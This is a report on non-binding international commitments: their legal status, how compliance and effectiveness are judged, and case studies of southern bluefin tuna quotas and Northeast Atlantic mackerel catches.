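# Non-binding international commitments: how well they are kept in fisheries, other commons and frontier AI

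## What a non-binding commitment is and how to judge whether it is kept

A non-binding commitment is a promise between governments, or by companies to governments, that creates no legal obligation under international law. Governments have made such promises to limit fish catches, keep debris out of orbit, pause nuclear tests and stop stealing trade secrets through computer networks. Since 2023, governments and companies have also made them about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Breaking such a promise is not in itself a breach of international law, so other governments have no legal claim on that ground, though they can protest, retaliate or stop keeping their own side. Even so, some of these promises have been kept for years. Judging which ones were kept, and whether keeping them made a difference, requires a few legal terms and some simple arithmetic.

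### Treaties and other promises

A treaty is a written agreement between states that international law governs, whatever its title. The International Law Commission, the UN's expert body for clarifying and codifying international law, has worked since 2023 on agreements that look like treaties but are not. In 2026 it provisionally adopted a definition covering written agreements between states, international organisations, or both that do not "as such" create rights or obligations under international law (Santalova, 2026, *The 77th Session of the ILC through the Eyes of Research Assistants*). The words "as such" allow for other legal effects. Fife (2026), in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*, explained for the drafting committee that such an agreement may still have binding effects under a country's own law, and that some members thought it could help to interpret a treaty.

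Whether an agreement is binding depends on the participants' common intention, which they often state in a clause. The commission's special rapporteur on the subject first proposed that an express clause should settle the question. The drafters weakened this to "normally sufficient" because a text can disclaim legal force in one article and set up a dispute-settlement procedure in another.

Private bodies fall outside the commission's definition, so an AI developer's pledge to a government is non-binding in the ordinary sense but is not an international agreement. Hollis (2020), in *Binding and Non-Binding Agreements*, guidelines for the Organization of American States, sorted agreements by the source of their force. A treaty gets its force from international law, a contract from domestic law, and what he called a political commitment only from politics or morality. All three require mutual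 consent to some future behaviour, so he treated one-sided declarations separately.

Other names indicate the type of document more than its legal force. A code of conduct sets standards of behaviour for a field of activity and is usually voluntary. A recommendation is a course of action that an international body proposes to its members. A joint statement, or communiqué, records what governments agreed to say together after a meeting. Much of it is often opinion, but it may also include promises about future behaviour, and only these can be kept or broken.

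Names such as "recommendation" and "resolution" can mislead readers about whether a measure is binding. Under the founding conventions of some fisheries commissions, including those for Atlantic tuna and the North-East Atlantic, a "recommendation" on catches binds every member that does not object within a set period. A resolution of the UN General Assembly sounds weightier but generally does not bind states, except on internal matters such as the UN budget. Fisheries measures can also apply to states outside the commission. As Franckx (2001) describes the 1995 UN Fish Stocks Agreement in *Fisheries Enforcement*, a state whose vessels fish in a regional body's area must join that body or apply its measures, and otherwise may not license its vessels to fish there.

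Courts have also had to decide whether a document is binding regardless of its title. The International Court of Justice treated a memorandum of understanding between Somalia and Kenya as a treaty. It also found a binding agreement in the minutes that Qatar and Bahrain signed in 1990, whereas the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea found none in the "Agreed Minutes" of 1974 between Bangladesh and Myanmar. The special rapporteur, Forteau (2025), notes in his *Second report on non-legally binding international agreements* that one of the tribunal's reasons was that the two countries had not put the minutes through the procedure their constitutions required for binding agreements. He also cites the South China Sea arbitration, where China argued that a series of bilateral statements reinforced one another until they became law. The arbitral tribunal rejected this argument, so repeating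 a political promise does not turn it into an obligation.

Some texts mix binding and non-binding provisions. Santalova reports that the Yaoundé Code of Conduct, on piracy and armed robbery at sea, is by its own terms non-binding except for one provision on mutual assistance. In Forteau's general view, a single binding provision makes the whole text a treaty, but he has promised to address such exceptions in his commentary.

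### What the verbs signal

Diplomats distinguish non-binding texts from treaties mainly through word choice. Portugal told the UN that its non-binding texts have "signatories" where a treaty has "parties", "sections" where a treaty has "articles", and the verbs "will" and "decide" where a treaty has "shall" and "agree". Malaysia described nearly the same practice. Iran avoids "entry into force" and even the word "agreement" in its non-binding texts. Minutes and communiqués report a meeting after the event, so their non-binding wording is "decided" and "would", and their binding wording is "agreed" and "shall". For example, "The participants decided that each would limit its catch to 10,000 tonnes" is ordinarily a political promise, while "The parties agreed that each shall limit its catch to 10,000 tonnes" is ordinarily a legal duty.

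Governments do not all treat the same verbs as non-binding. In its *Guidance on Non-Binding Documents*, the US State Department's Office of Treaty Affairs tells negotiators to avoid "shall", "agree" and "undertake" and to write "should", "intend to" or "expect to". It also advises against "will", because in American practice that word does not rule out a binding commitment. A text saying that governments "will" cut their catches could therefore be read as political in Lisbon but leave lawyers in Washington unsure whether it is binding. Drafters can also soften a mandatory verb with the words that follow it, as in Hollis's example, "shall work towards". The safest course is to state in the document itself that it is not legally binding, as the State Department suggests.

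### Kept, deep and effective

Suppose the fleets fishing a stock normally land 80,000 tonnes a year, and their governments announce a total allowable catch (TAC) of 100,000 tonnes. A TAC is the total weight of a stock that may be caught in a year. If the fleets land 80,000 tonnes again, every government has kept its commitment, but the catch has not changed.

Compliance is how closely an actor's behaviour matches the terms of the commitment. Depth is how far the actor must depart from what it would have done anyway to keep the commitment. Effectiveness is the change in behaviour, or in the resource, that the commitment caused. Here compliance is perfect, but depth and effectiveness are both zero.

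If the same governments instead set the TAC at 50,000 tonnes and the fleets land 60,000, they exceed the limit by a fifth, and a compliance table would list them as failures. But if the fleets would otherwise have landed 80,000 tonnes, this limit reduced the catch by 20,000 tonnes, while the one they complied with earlier didn't reduce it at all. Scholars therefore dispute whether a high rate of compliance proves anything about an agreement's worth.

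Effectiveness is harder to establish than compliance, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the agreement. If fuel prices doubled in the same season, the fleets might have landed 60,000 tonnes even without a TAC. Catches can also fall because the stock has collapsed. Assessing compliance is difficult too, because the result depends on who counted the catch. Monitoring means collecting information about what parties do, including their own reports. Verification means checking a party's claims against evidence it does not control, such as an inspector's count at the port or a satellite track. Without verification, a government that lands 60,000 tonnes but reports 50,000 can appear to have kept within its limit.

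### Why states break limits they all want

A fish stock on the high seas is a commons, meaning a resource that many can use, that shrinks or degrades with use, and that is hard to keep others from using. Riddell, writing from New Zealand's fisheries ministry, describes the simplest version of the problem in *Purely high-seas fisheries*. Two states fish the same stock, and State A restrains its fleet. The stock recovers a little, but State B catches the extra fish without giving up anything itself. State A then has no reason to keep restraining its fleet, so it stops.

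The same logic applies with ten states, each of which can either refrain or take an extra catch. The extra catch is worth 3 to the state that takes it, but it thins the stock, so all ten states, including the taker, lose 0.5 each, or 5 in total. Taking the extra catch therefore leaves a state 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 better off, whatever the other nine do.

| Other states that take | Result for a state that refrains | Result for a state that takes |
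|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 3 | −1.5 | 1 |
| 6 | −3 | −0.5 |
| 9 | −4.5 | −2 |

In every row, the right-hand figure is 2.5 higher. A state that reasons one season at a time will therefore take, and so will the rest, and each ends at 3 − (10 × 0.5) = −2. If all ten had refrained, each would have ended at 0. This can happen even if no state is malicious or confused about the science. Defection means taking the gain from breaking a shared limit while others keep it, openly or in secret, and the top row shows how much a state gains by doing so.

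A promise alone does not change any figure in the table, but repetition can make restraint the better choice. Suppose that the states meet every season and all refrain until one takes, after which all take in every later season. A state that breaks the limit gains 2.5 once, then loses 2 in each later season compared with continued restraint. Let *d* be the weight that a government gives to next season relative to this one. Restraint is at least as good as taking if the weighted sum of the later losses, 2*d*/(1 − *d*), is at least 2.5, which requires *d* ≥ 5/9, or about 0.56. A government that values next season's fish at six-tenths of this season's will therefore keep the limit, but one that faces an election or a bankrupt fleet this winter may give next season too little weight to do so.

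That result assumes that the others notice at once. If a defector can hide for *n* seasons, it collects 2.5 in each of them before the losses start, and the condition for keeping the limit becomes *dⁿ* ≥ 5/9. A government must then weight next year at about 0.75 or more if it could hide for two seasons, and about 0.89 or more if it could hide for five. Slow or poor observation can therefore lead states to break a limit that all ten would have kept if defection were noticed at once.

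If every breach is penalised, the penalty has to exceed the 2.5 that a state gains by breaching to remove the temptation within a single season. If only one breach in four is detected, the penalty has to exceed 10. It could be a fine, a closed export market or the loss of something else the state wants from the other nine.

Retaliation by overfishing is a poor substitute because it hurts the states that carry it out. If one state overfishes and the other nine refrain, each of the nine loses 0.5, but if the nine overfish in response, each loses 2. As a group, they therefore have good reason to overlook a single cheat, and a cheat who knows this will take the threat less seriously.

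Making a promise legally binding helps only to the extent that breaking a treaty has worse consequences, or draws more observation, than breaking a political promise. The difference in consequences can matter, but it is sometimes small, because few treaties on shared resources come with a court that every party must obey.

It is debatable how much actual non-compliance fits this picture. Riddell sets out the rival "managerial" view of Abram and Antonia Chayes, who held that states seldom break their obligations wilfully. They thought the usual causes were vague wording, a lack of money or trained staff, and the time it takes to change domestic rules. Their remedy was discussion and help, and they considered trade penalties largely a waste of time. For Riddell, compliance depends on self-interest, on whether states regard a rule and the way it was made as fair, and on whether they have the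 means to carry it out. These views may be compatible, but they point to different evidence. Sending inspectors should help if a state overfishes because it has none, but a state that overfishes because the extra catch is worth 2.5 may not want them.

### Why governments choose the weaker form

Charles Lipson (1991), in *Why Are Some International Agreements Informal?*, gave the main reasons why many governments that want restraint do not insist on a treaty. An informal agreement is quick to make, avoids the political obstacles of ratification, lets governments revise or drop it as circumstances change, and spares them a formal and visible national pledge.

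Ratification is a serious obstacle for fisheries treaties. In November 1993 the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) approved a treaty on the control of high-seas fishing vessels. It needed 25 acceptances to enter into force. It had 22 when Franckx was writing his study of it, and was still not in force when the study appeared in 2001. The 1995 Fish Stocks Agreement did not enter into force until December 2001. A non-binding text, by contrast, can operate from the day governments adopt it. The British government need not notify Parliament of such a text, according to the UK Parliament's guide to procedure. In the United States, however, the State Department has been required since September 2023 to send Congress those non-binding instruments likely to affect foreign policy significantly, according to *Amendments to the Case-Zablocki Act Concerning Reporting and Publication of International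 Agreements*.

*Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, 2000) treats legal force as a matter of degree. An agreement can be stronger or weaker in how strongly it binds the parties, how precise it is, and how much power it gives third parties to interpret and apply it. Under a weaker agreement, a government gives up less sovereignty, can learn while the facts are uncertain, and can compromise more easily with states that have different interests. Weaker agreements can therefore bring in parties that would refuse a treaty.

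In the ten-state game, if seven states refrain and three take, the seven lose 1.5 each, which is better than the 2 each state loses when all ten take. If only six refrain, they lose 2 each, so they do no better than if every state took. A soft promise that seven states join can therefore do more than a strict one that only six join, provided the seventh state keeps it.

Judging whether a non-binding commitment is kept requires evidence, and the same questions apply to a tuna quota and to a company's pledge about its AI models. What did the parties promise, and how much did it differ from what they would have done anyway? Who checked, and did the checker rely on the parties' own figures? What were the consequences of breaking the promise, and who was willing to impose them? Did the parties still keep the promise once the temptation to break it grew or the governments that made it had left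 office?

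## Southern bluefin tuna: one fishery under voluntary, binding and verified limits

Australia, Japan and New Zealand set voluntary quotas for southern bluefin tuna in the mid-1980s, made them binding by treaty in 1994, and have tracked individual fish from the vessel to the market since 2010. The quotas stayed the same for several years before and after 1994, so the case comes close to isolating the effect of making a voluntary limit binding.

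All southern bluefin appear to belong to one population, which spawns south of Java. Young fish move along the coast of southern Australia, where Australian boats catch them near the surface. Older fish spread across the southern oceans, where Japanese vessels catch them on longlines, each carrying thousands of baited hooks. The species matures at 8 to 12 years and can live past 40, so it recovers slowly from overfishing. Japan's catch peaked at about 78,000 tonnes in 1961 and Australia's at 21,500 in 1982. Most of the world's catch is eaten as sashimi in Japan.

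### Voluntary quotas, 1983 to 1994

In the early 1980s scientists from the three countries warned that the parent stock, the fish old enough to breed, was shrinking. Australia capped its own catch at 21,000 tonnes for the 1983–84 season and at 14,500 for the next. The three countries took longer to agree. In August 1985 they accepted that the stock was too small but disagreed on how to reduce fishing, according to The Press' *No agreement on tuna quotas* (1985). Japan's first limit, 23,150 tonnes, applied from March 1986.

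Caton, who edited a review of the fishery for an FAO expert consultation, compiled the limits and the reported catches in tonnes. The limits agreed each year covered seasons that opened between October of that year and the following March. In the first four rows, Japan's catches are for the calendar year after the agreement.

| Limits agreed in | Australia: catch of limit | Japan: catch of limit | New Zealand: catch of limit |
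|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 13,486 of 14,500 (−7%) | 20,393, no limit | 94, limit of 10,000 fish |
| 1985 | 13,237 of 14,500 (−9%) | 15,522 of 23,150 (−33%) | 82 of 1,000 (−92%) |
| 1986 | 11,308 of 11,500 (−2%) | 13,955 of 19,500 (−28%) | 59 of 1,000 (−94%) |
| 1987 | 10,976 of 11,500 (−5%) | 11,422 of 19,500 (−41%) | 93 of 1,000 (−91%) |
| 1988 | 5,984 of 6,250 (−4%) | 9,150 of 8,800 (+4%) | 424 of 450 (−6%) |
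| 1989 | 4,848 of 5,265 (−8%) | 7,056 of 6,065 (+16%) | 519 of 420 (+24%) |
| 1990 | 4,315 of 5,265 (−18%) | no figure; limit 6,065 | 160 of 420 (−62%) |

Australia stayed within its limit every season. Japan exceeded its limit in 1989 and 1990. The 4% overshoot for 1989 may be too low, because Japan had changed the formula for converting a fish's length into its weight. Under the old formula, its 1989 catch would have been close to 10,500 tonnes, or 19% over the limit. New Zealand exceeded its limit by 24% in 1990, but this was only 99 tonnes.

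The record for the last voluntary years is thinner. Campbell's *Change in Fleet Capacity and Ownership of Harvesting Rights* puts the three countries' combined landings at around 11,300 tonnes a year from 1989–90 to 1998, against combined quotas of about 11,750. Dorning's *From Voluntary to Monitored*, a student paper at the University of Oregon, reports that Japan caught 17% less than its quota in 1992 and 15% less in 1993, while Australia caught 2% and 7% less. Those percentages imply a combined catch of little more than 10,000 tonnes a year. The two accounts differ by about a tenth, but both show the countries staying within their limits.

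Some of Dorning's figures for earlier years are wrong. She put Australia 69% over its quota in 1988 because she divided its catch for the calendar year (10,591 tonnes) by a limit of 6,250 tonnes that took effect only that October. She also put Japan 20 to 25% over its limit from 1988 to 1990, but Japan reported catching 11,422 tonnes in 1988, when its limit was 19,500.

Japan's first three limits did not require its fleet to catch less than it otherwise would have. The fleet's catch fell each year because there were fewer fish, and the limit stayed far above what it could land. Deriso and Bayliff (1991), in *World Meeting on Stock Assessment of Bluefin Tunas*, recorded that catches had reached the agreed quotas only in 1989. That year's limit of 8,800 tonnes was the first to constrain the Japanese fleet, at 23% below its 1988 catch. The next limit, 6,065 tonnes, was 47% below the 1988 catch.

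Australia's first quota, 14,500 tonnes, was nearly a quarter below its average catch of 18,900 tonnes over the three seasons to 1983–84. The quota was legally binding in Australia, although the promise between governments that it carried out had no legal force. The government divided the quota among individual boats as shares that owners could sell, and Campbell found that over half the boats with quota left the fishery within twelve months.

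Japan also stood to lose access to Australian and New Zealand waters, where its longliners needed permission to work. From 1989, joint ventures let them catch part of both countries' quotas. Australia made 2,070 tonnes of its quota available through these ventures for the 1991–92 season.

### The treaty and its deadlock

The three governments signed the Convention for the Conservation of Southern Bluefin Tuna in 1993, and it took effect in May 1994. It created a commission, the CCSBT, to set the TAC and divide it among members. The national quotas remained at 5,265, 6,065 and 420 tonnes. As Dorning points out, members' duties changed little, and the treaty set no penalty for exceeding a quota.

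Reported catches barely changed either. Australia and New Zealand later gave annual catch figures to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS, *Matters for further elaboration by the Parties*, 1999). Australia stayed under its quota every year from 1994 to 1998. Japan reported 6,064 tonnes in 1994, 5,866 in 1995 and 6,320 in 1996, when it was 4% over its quota.

In December 1996 a surveillance flight found at least 50 longliners in a prime tuna ground that Japan had officially closed. Forty were Japanese, according to *Considerations of the Implications of Large Unreported Catches of Southern Bluefin Tuna* (Polacheck and Davies, 2008). Japan's quota for 1997 was 308 tonnes lower than usual, which the court filing attributes to illegal fishing. The commission did little else to improve its checks on catches, though Japan tightened some rules for its own fleet.

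Meanwhile, the reported catches of Indonesia, Korea and Taiwan, which were outside the treaty, rose from about 2,050 tonnes in 1994 to about 5,000 in 1998, when they equalled over two-fifths of the three members' combined quotas. The members invited them to join, but they wanted shares that reflected their catches, and giving them any share of the same TAC would have reduced the existing members' quotas.

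The members then disagreed over catch limits. Japan believed that the stock was recovering and wanted a larger quota, an experimental fishing programme that would allow extra catches to collect data on the stock, or both. Australia and New Zealand thought a recovery less likely and opposed any increase. The commission could not set a TAC unless all three agreed, and it set none for 1998 or the next five years.

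In 1998 Japan went ahead with the experiment alone. It caught 1,464 tonnes on top of a commercial catch of 6,038 tonnes, for a total 24% above its old quota. Australia and New Zealand closed their ports and fishing zones to Japan's southern bluefin longliners. They also objected to the programme's design, which let the share of fishing in most survey areas differ from the plan by up to half. In their view, vessels could use this freedom to stay near recently fished grounds, which would weaken the science and might increase the catch.

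Japan began another season of experimental fishing in June 1999. The tuna convention allowed binding settlement of a dispute only if every party consented, so Australia and New Zealand started arbitration under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea and asked ITLOS for an interim order. On 27 August 1999 the tribunal ordered all three states to keep to their last agreed quotas and to count experimental catches against them. A year later the arbitrators ruled that the tuna convention's dispute clause left them without jurisdiction, and they revoked the order.

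The three governments agreed in 2001 to run an experimental programme jointly, according to The Japan Times' *Japan's efforts to responsibly manage southern bluefin tuna resources bear fruit* (2001). A TAC was set again only when Australia, Indonesia, Japan, Korea, New Zealand and Taiwan agreed on 14,040 tonnes, as Just Food reported. The treaty was binding, but during the six years without a TAC the three original members kept to their old quotas voluntarily, apart from Japan's experimental catches.

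### The 2006 market review

Every catch figure given so far came from the fleets or their governments. The experts who met in 1990 considered Japan's logbook figures accurate, but within a few years other scientists began to worry about unreported catches. Critics claimed that traders were selling far more tuna than the members' quotas allowed, and in the late 1990s the commission's scientific committee received an analysis of Japanese market statistics. Those who submitted the analysis withdrew it because the statistics were hard to interpret.

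In 2005 the Australian government presented the commission with a new analysis that used material from Australia's tuna industry. Australia and Japan agreed to an independent review of the Japanese market and a review of Australia's tuna farms, where companies fatten wild-caught young fish in cages. Farm operators count the fish by underwater video and multiply the count by the average weight of a sample. If the sample contains too many small fish, they will underestimate the catch that counts against the quota.

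The market review was possible because nearly all southern bluefin is sold in Japan, much of it as whole fish at more than 14 wholesale auctions. From the auction totals, the panel had to subtract repeat sales of fish that passed through more than one market, imports from other fleets and fish from Australian farms. It then had to add fish that supermarkets and others bought directly.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that auctions record sales of 8,000 tonnes in a year, of which 1,000 are double counts and 1,500 are imported or farmed. Japanese vessels then supplied the other 5,500 tonnes. Suppose also that they reported a catch of 6,000 tonnes. If half their catch goes through auctions, they caught 11,000 tonnes, and 5,000 are unreported. If three-quarters goes through auctions, they caught about 7,300 tonnes, and only about 1,300 are unreported. The estimate therefore depends heavily on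 the share that bypasses the auctions, for which there was little direct evidence.

Timing is another difficulty because frozen tuna can stay in storage for years. The commission's scientists assumed that traders sold each year's catch over the following two years, about 70% in the first and 30% in the second.

The panel's members disagreed on some details, so they gave two sets of estimates. The commission kept the panel's report confidential, but its scientific bodies published figures based on it. According to Polacheck and Davies, both sets imply about 178,000 tonnes of unreported catch from 1985 to 2005. The estimated discrepancy was between −3% and +7% of Japan's reported catch for 1984 to 1988, but exceeded 100% from 1990, and 200% in some years. It therefore emerged at about the time the quota began to constrain the Japanese fleet and first gave it a reason to underreport.

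The apparent compliance of the early 1990s, at the end of the voluntary period, may have been the result of underreporting. About 133,000 tonnes of the excess were caught in 1994–2005 and some 45,000 before the treaty, mostly after 1988. That is roughly 9,000 tonnes a year, when the three countries were reporting catches of about 11,300 tonnes against combined quotas of 11,750. The scientific bodies thought it most realistic that between 25% and 75% of the unreported fish came from fishing trips that Japanese vessels had logged. Even a quarter of 9,000 tonnes would have put Japan about 37% over its quota in years when its reported catch was at the limit.

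It is still uncertain how much of the missing catch was Japanese. Japan acknowledged a substantial unreported catch for 2005, and the commission cut Japan's quota by about half. Figures in the Japanese fishing industry also acknowledged unreported catches in 2007. But Japan's admission covered a single fishing year, while the estimates of the missing catch went back two decades. Japan's scientists had based their stock assessments in the late 1990s on official catches alone, and the commission's scientific committee could not agree on any estimate of unreported catch to use instead. *Assessment of IUU fishing for Southern Bluefin Tuna* (Polacheck 2012), a peer-reviewed paper on illegal, unreported and unregulated fishing, still described the Japanese fleet's large share as the committee's assumption.

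The best evidence for Japan's defenders comes from observer records. If crews had simply under-reported their catches on legal trips, their true catch rates in some years would have been two to three times those in their logbooks, but observers on board saw no such gap. In later years, New Zealand had observers on nearly every Japanese vessel in its waters. Australia's observers covered at least a fifth of fishing in most years, and Australia also inspected the vessels' freezers before and after fishing.

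Polacheck and Davies looked for other places the fish could have come from. They calculated that at most 36% of the days Japan's registered southern bluefin vessels could have fished fell within the official season, so the fleet had ample time to fish outside it. They also pointed to a part of the eastern Indian Ocean that Japan had never formally closed, where reported fishing rose sharply after 1989. Crews recorded few southern bluefin there, but the species is hard to tell from bigeye tuna once frozen and gutted. This evidence is circumstantial, and both researchers worked for the national research agency of Australia, Japan's opponent in the quota dispute.

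It is also unclear when the gap opened. If more fish bypassed the auctions than the panel assumed, substantial under-reporting would have begun in the 1980s, before any quota constrained Japan. In that case, quotas would not have started the misreporting, and the fleet would have had another motive. Polacheck and Davies mention tax as a possibility. The official catch figures would also be even less reliable.

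### Papers for each fish and a formula for the quota

The commission's catch documentation scheme, which began in 2010, follows each fish from capture to first sale. Each fish gets a numbered tag when it is killed, and its length and weight are recorded. Forms that authorised officials must validate then accompany it through transfers between ships, landing and export. Members must refuse southern bluefin that arrives without the right forms. ASBTIA, the Australian industry's association, describes similar checks in Australia, where the regulator compares logbooks with records from the companies that receive the fish.

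An inspector at a Tokyo auction can use the tags and forms to trace a fish to a vessel and a national quota, so nobody has to estimate how many tuna were sold twice. The check is strongest when one country exports the fish and another imports it, because each has its own record. When Japanese vessels land fish for sale in Japan, the same government oversees both the catch and the sale. The scheme does not record fish that crews discard at sea. The CCSBT also requires satellite tracking of vessels, and in 2013 it hired the auditing firm SAI Global to assess each member's management system. It says it will move the documents to an electronic system on 1 April 2027.

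A management procedure is a formula, chosen in advance, that converts data about the stock into a TAC. Members therefore don't have to negotiate each new total from scratch, the problem that caused the deadlock of 1998. Scientists test candidate formulas on simulated fish stocks before members choose one. An earlier procedure, which relied on Japanese catch rates, was adopted but never put into operation, and the market review left the reliability of those catch rates in doubt. The commission adopted a new procedure in 2011. The current version, the Cape Town Procedure, has guided TACs since 2021.

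The procedure uses three kinds of data:

- Gene tagging estimates the number of two-year-old fish. Scientists take tissue from young tuna, release them and look for the same DNA in later catches. Fewer matches mean more fish.
- Close-kin analysis estimates the number of adults. Scientists look for parents and offspring, or half-siblings, among sampled fish, and find fewer related pairs when there are more adults.
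- Catch rates from Japanese longliners give the number of tuna caught for a given number of hooks.

CCSBT's *Total Allowable Catch and its Allocation* gives the calculation for 2027 to 2029. The formula adds the catch-rate and close-kin terms to 1 and multiplies the result by the gene-tagging term:

(1 + 0.36132 + 0.00841) × 1 = 1.36973

This would have raised the existing TAC of 20,647 tonnes by about 7,630 tonnes, but the procedure caps any increase at 3,000 tonnes, so the new TAC was 23,647 tonnes. Nearly all of the increase came from the catch-rate term, which still depends on data from the Japanese fleet. The two genetic methods need fish samples but do not rely on captains' logbooks.

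Members can depart from the formula in exceptional circumstances. In 2026 the scientific committee decided that an unusually high catch rate for 2025 was exceptional, but it judged the risk to the stock low and left its advice unchanged. The commission then adopted the 23,647 tonnes. Even in this fishery, members have resolved only that the procedure "shall be used to guide" the TAC, not that it must be followed.

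The members also have an agreed table of percentage shares, unlike the states that fish Northeast Atlantic mackerel. Before the commission amended the table in 2026, Japan and Australia each had 35.6%. Members now also have to compensate for catching too much. Indonesia, for example, has had to give back 91.3 tonnes a year under a plan that runs until 2026.

### Separating the treaty from the checks

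Assessments from around 2009 put the breeding stock at about 5% of its unfished level. In 2026 the CCSBT estimated it at 28%, with a range of 21 to 37%, up from 23% in 2023. The commission's target is an even chance of exceeding 30% by 2035, which it expects to reach as early as 2028. The starting point is uncertain because scientists have since changed how they measure breeding capacity. The Australian Department of Agriculture's *Commission for the Conservation of Southern Bluefin Tuna* page says that overfishing reduced the species to 10% of unfished levels. A recovery from 10% would be nearly threefold, compared with more than fivefold from 5%.

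The recovery since 2009 cannot show how much the catch documentation scheme or any other measure contributed. Southern bluefin take 8 to 12 years to mature, so every fish that joined the breeding stock before about 2018 had hatched before the scheme began. The scheme may have helped more of them survive, but so did the cut in Japan's quota in 2007, and a run of good spawning years could have had the same effect. Korea, Taiwan and Indonesia had also come under the commission's quotas by 2008, so less of the catch was outside any limit.

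When a treaty made the limits binding in 1994, the three members and their quotas stayed the same, so comparing the years before and after gives a cleaner test of legal force. The hidden catch averaged about 11,000 tonnes a year from 1994 to 2005, compared with roughly 9,000 in the last five voluntary years. There is no sign in these figures that legal force made fleets report honestly. Because the figures rest on slightly different baselines and on disputed market data, they don't show that the treaty made matters worse, and hidden catches might have grown even more without it.

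Outside evidence, however, had more effect than years of suspicion about Japanese catches, which changed little in the commission. A small cut in Japan's quota followed the surveillance flight of 1996, and a cut of about half followed the market review. The treaty may have mattered at that point by providing a standing body to receive the evidence, reduce the quota and require documents from importers. Three governments with only an informal arrangement might have found this harder, especially after other fleets arrived.

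However, the three countries began checks before they had a treaty. In 1991, under the voluntary arrangement, they started a real-time monitoring programme on the high seas with 12 Japanese longliners and observers from all three countries. Australia gave up part of its quota to cover the programme's catch. The programme's observer records end in 1994, the year the treaty took effect.

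## Northeast Atlantic mackerel: an agreed total without agreed shares

Northeast Atlantic mackerel is overfished in public, whereas it took a review of Japan's fish markets to reveal how much southern bluefin tuna had gone unreported. Each government announces a mackerel quota, its fleet lands roughly that amount, and the quotas usually add up to far more than scientists advise. The governments mostly accept the science but disagree about how to divide the total, and since 2010 they have had no set of quotas that all of them accept.

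### Who advises and who decides

The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES) is an intergovernmental scientific body that advises governments on catches in the North Atlantic. Its scientists estimate the mackerel spawning stock, the total weight of fish that breed in a year, from catch records, surveys and tagged fish. Each autumn they publish the largest catch their rules allow. ICES's *Mackerel (Scomber scombrus) in subareas 1-8 and 14* (2025) gives two thresholds used in those rules. Below about 4.12 million tonnes of spawning fish, ICES advises a lower fishing rate. The lower threshold, about 3.07 million tonnes, is the smallest spawning stock that has produced good numbers of young fish in the past. ICES put the 2025 stock at 2.74 million tonnes, below both thresholds.

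Governments then try to agree on a total at yearly "coastal state consultations". Defra, the British fisheries ministry, lists the parties in *Agreed record of fisheries consultations* (2025) as the UK, the EU, the Faroe Islands, Greenland, Iceland, Norway and Russia. The North-East Atlantic Fisheries Commission (NEAFC), a treaty body, adopts measures for international waters, which supplied 25% of the catch in 2023 and 14% in 2024. A British spokesperson quoted by Ocean and Coastal Futures said the coastal states must agree the total first. Each government sets the quota for its own fleet.

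The delegations record the outcome in an Agreed Record, a signed minute of what they decided. The UK government's *Agreed Record of Fisheries Consultations* (2025) contains the one that the Faroes, Iceland, Norway and the UK signed on 15 December 2025. The four delegations "decided to recommend" its arrangements to their authorities, and most of its other verbs are "noted", "decided" and "would". By the usual conventions for minutes, this is the wording of a political promise. The paragraph on the total catch fits this pattern less well, because the delegations "agreed" that 299,010 tonnes "should" be the total and "agreed that they would" set their quotas to match.

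The record appears to be non-binding, though this is inferred from its wording. It has no clause on its legal status, no ratification procedure and no means of settling disputes. It does provide for 12 months' notice of withdrawal after 2028, as a treaty might, but the delegations only "noted" that the arrangements would apply throughout 2028 and "indicated" that they would continue to apply them afterwards. A court could still decide otherwise, as one did when it found that the minutes Qatar and Bahrain signed in 1990 were binding. The quotas become binding on fishing companies when each government writes them into its own law.

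### How the old shares broke down

Iceland caught 363 tonnes of mackerel in 2005, 36,706 in 2007 and 112,286 in 2008. The Faroese catch rose from 9,769 tonnes in 2005 to 122,050 in 2011, and Greenland's from 62 tonnes in 2011 to 78,581 in 2014. The northern waters around these countries and in the Norwegian Sea supplied a tenth of the total catch in 2005 and almost half in 2014. Iceland could hardly have multiplied its catch 300 times in three years if the fish had not been there. Landings are still imperfect evidence of where fish live, because a government that wants a bigger share has a reason to build up a record of catches. According to Fishnews' *ИКЕС повысил рекомендации по скумбрии, путассу и сельди*, a Russian trade report, climate change is shifting stocks between countries' waters and making quota talks harder.

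A division based on past catches would have given Iceland almost nothing. Suppose State A claims 80% of the catch from a stock because it has historically taken that share, and State B claims 50% because half the fish now spend the season in its waters. Both claims can be defended, but they add up to 130%. If scientists advise a catch of 100,000 tonnes and each state takes its claimed share, the two fleets land 130,000 tonnes, although neither state disputes the science. If the scientists halve their advice, the fleets land 65,000 tonnes, which is still 30% above the advice.

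Norway and the Faroes declared a total of their own for 2009, and Iceland set its own quota. From 2010, ICES had no internationally agreed quotas to list, so it added up what each party had declared, including quota carried over between years.

| Year | ICES advice (tonnes) | Sum of declared quotas | Catch | Catch above advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 527,000–572,000 | 885,000 | 877,420 | 53% |
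| 2014 | 927,000–1,011,000 | 1,392,000 | 1,401,766 | 39% |
| 2016 | 773,842 | 1,057,000 | 1,100,286 | 42% |
| 2018 | 550,948 | 998,000 | 1,023,779 | 86% |
| 2019 | 770,358 | 864,000 | 838,441 | 9% |
| 2021 | 852,284 | 1,199,103 | 1,082,656 | 27% |
| 2023 | 782,066 | 1,188,265 | 1,056,526 | 35% |
| 2024 | 739,386 | 990,582 | 897,701 | 21% |

Where the advice was a range, the last column compares the catch with the upper limit. The excess was largest in 2018 and only 9% in 2019. ICES puts the average excess since 2010 at 39%. Its annual figures to 2024 give the same average and imply that fleets caught about 4.1 million tonnes more than advised over 15 years.

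Between 2010 and 2024, the total catch never exceeded the declared quotas by more than about 4%, and from 2021 it was roughly 10% below them. Fleets as a whole therefore complied almost perfectly with the limits their own governments set.

Catches were not well restrained in the earlier period of agreed totals either. In 2005 the catch was 30% above the agreed total, although that total left out some fishing in international waters. ICES estimated that 66,022 tonnes, or 12% of the catch, were missing from official figures that year. By 2014 this gap was below 1%, and ICES has listed no such catch since 2018. The gap may have closed because governments set generous quotas, which gave fleets less reason to hide their catch, but better checks at the ports could also have closed it.

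### The arithmetic of 2026

In September 2025, ICES advised a catch of no more than 174,357 tonnes for 2026, 70% less than its previous advice. It gave three reasons: the stock had shrunk, its rules required a reduced fishing rate because the stock had fallen below the lower threshold, and a new assessment method had changed its view of the stock. Overfishing therefore explains only part of the cut.

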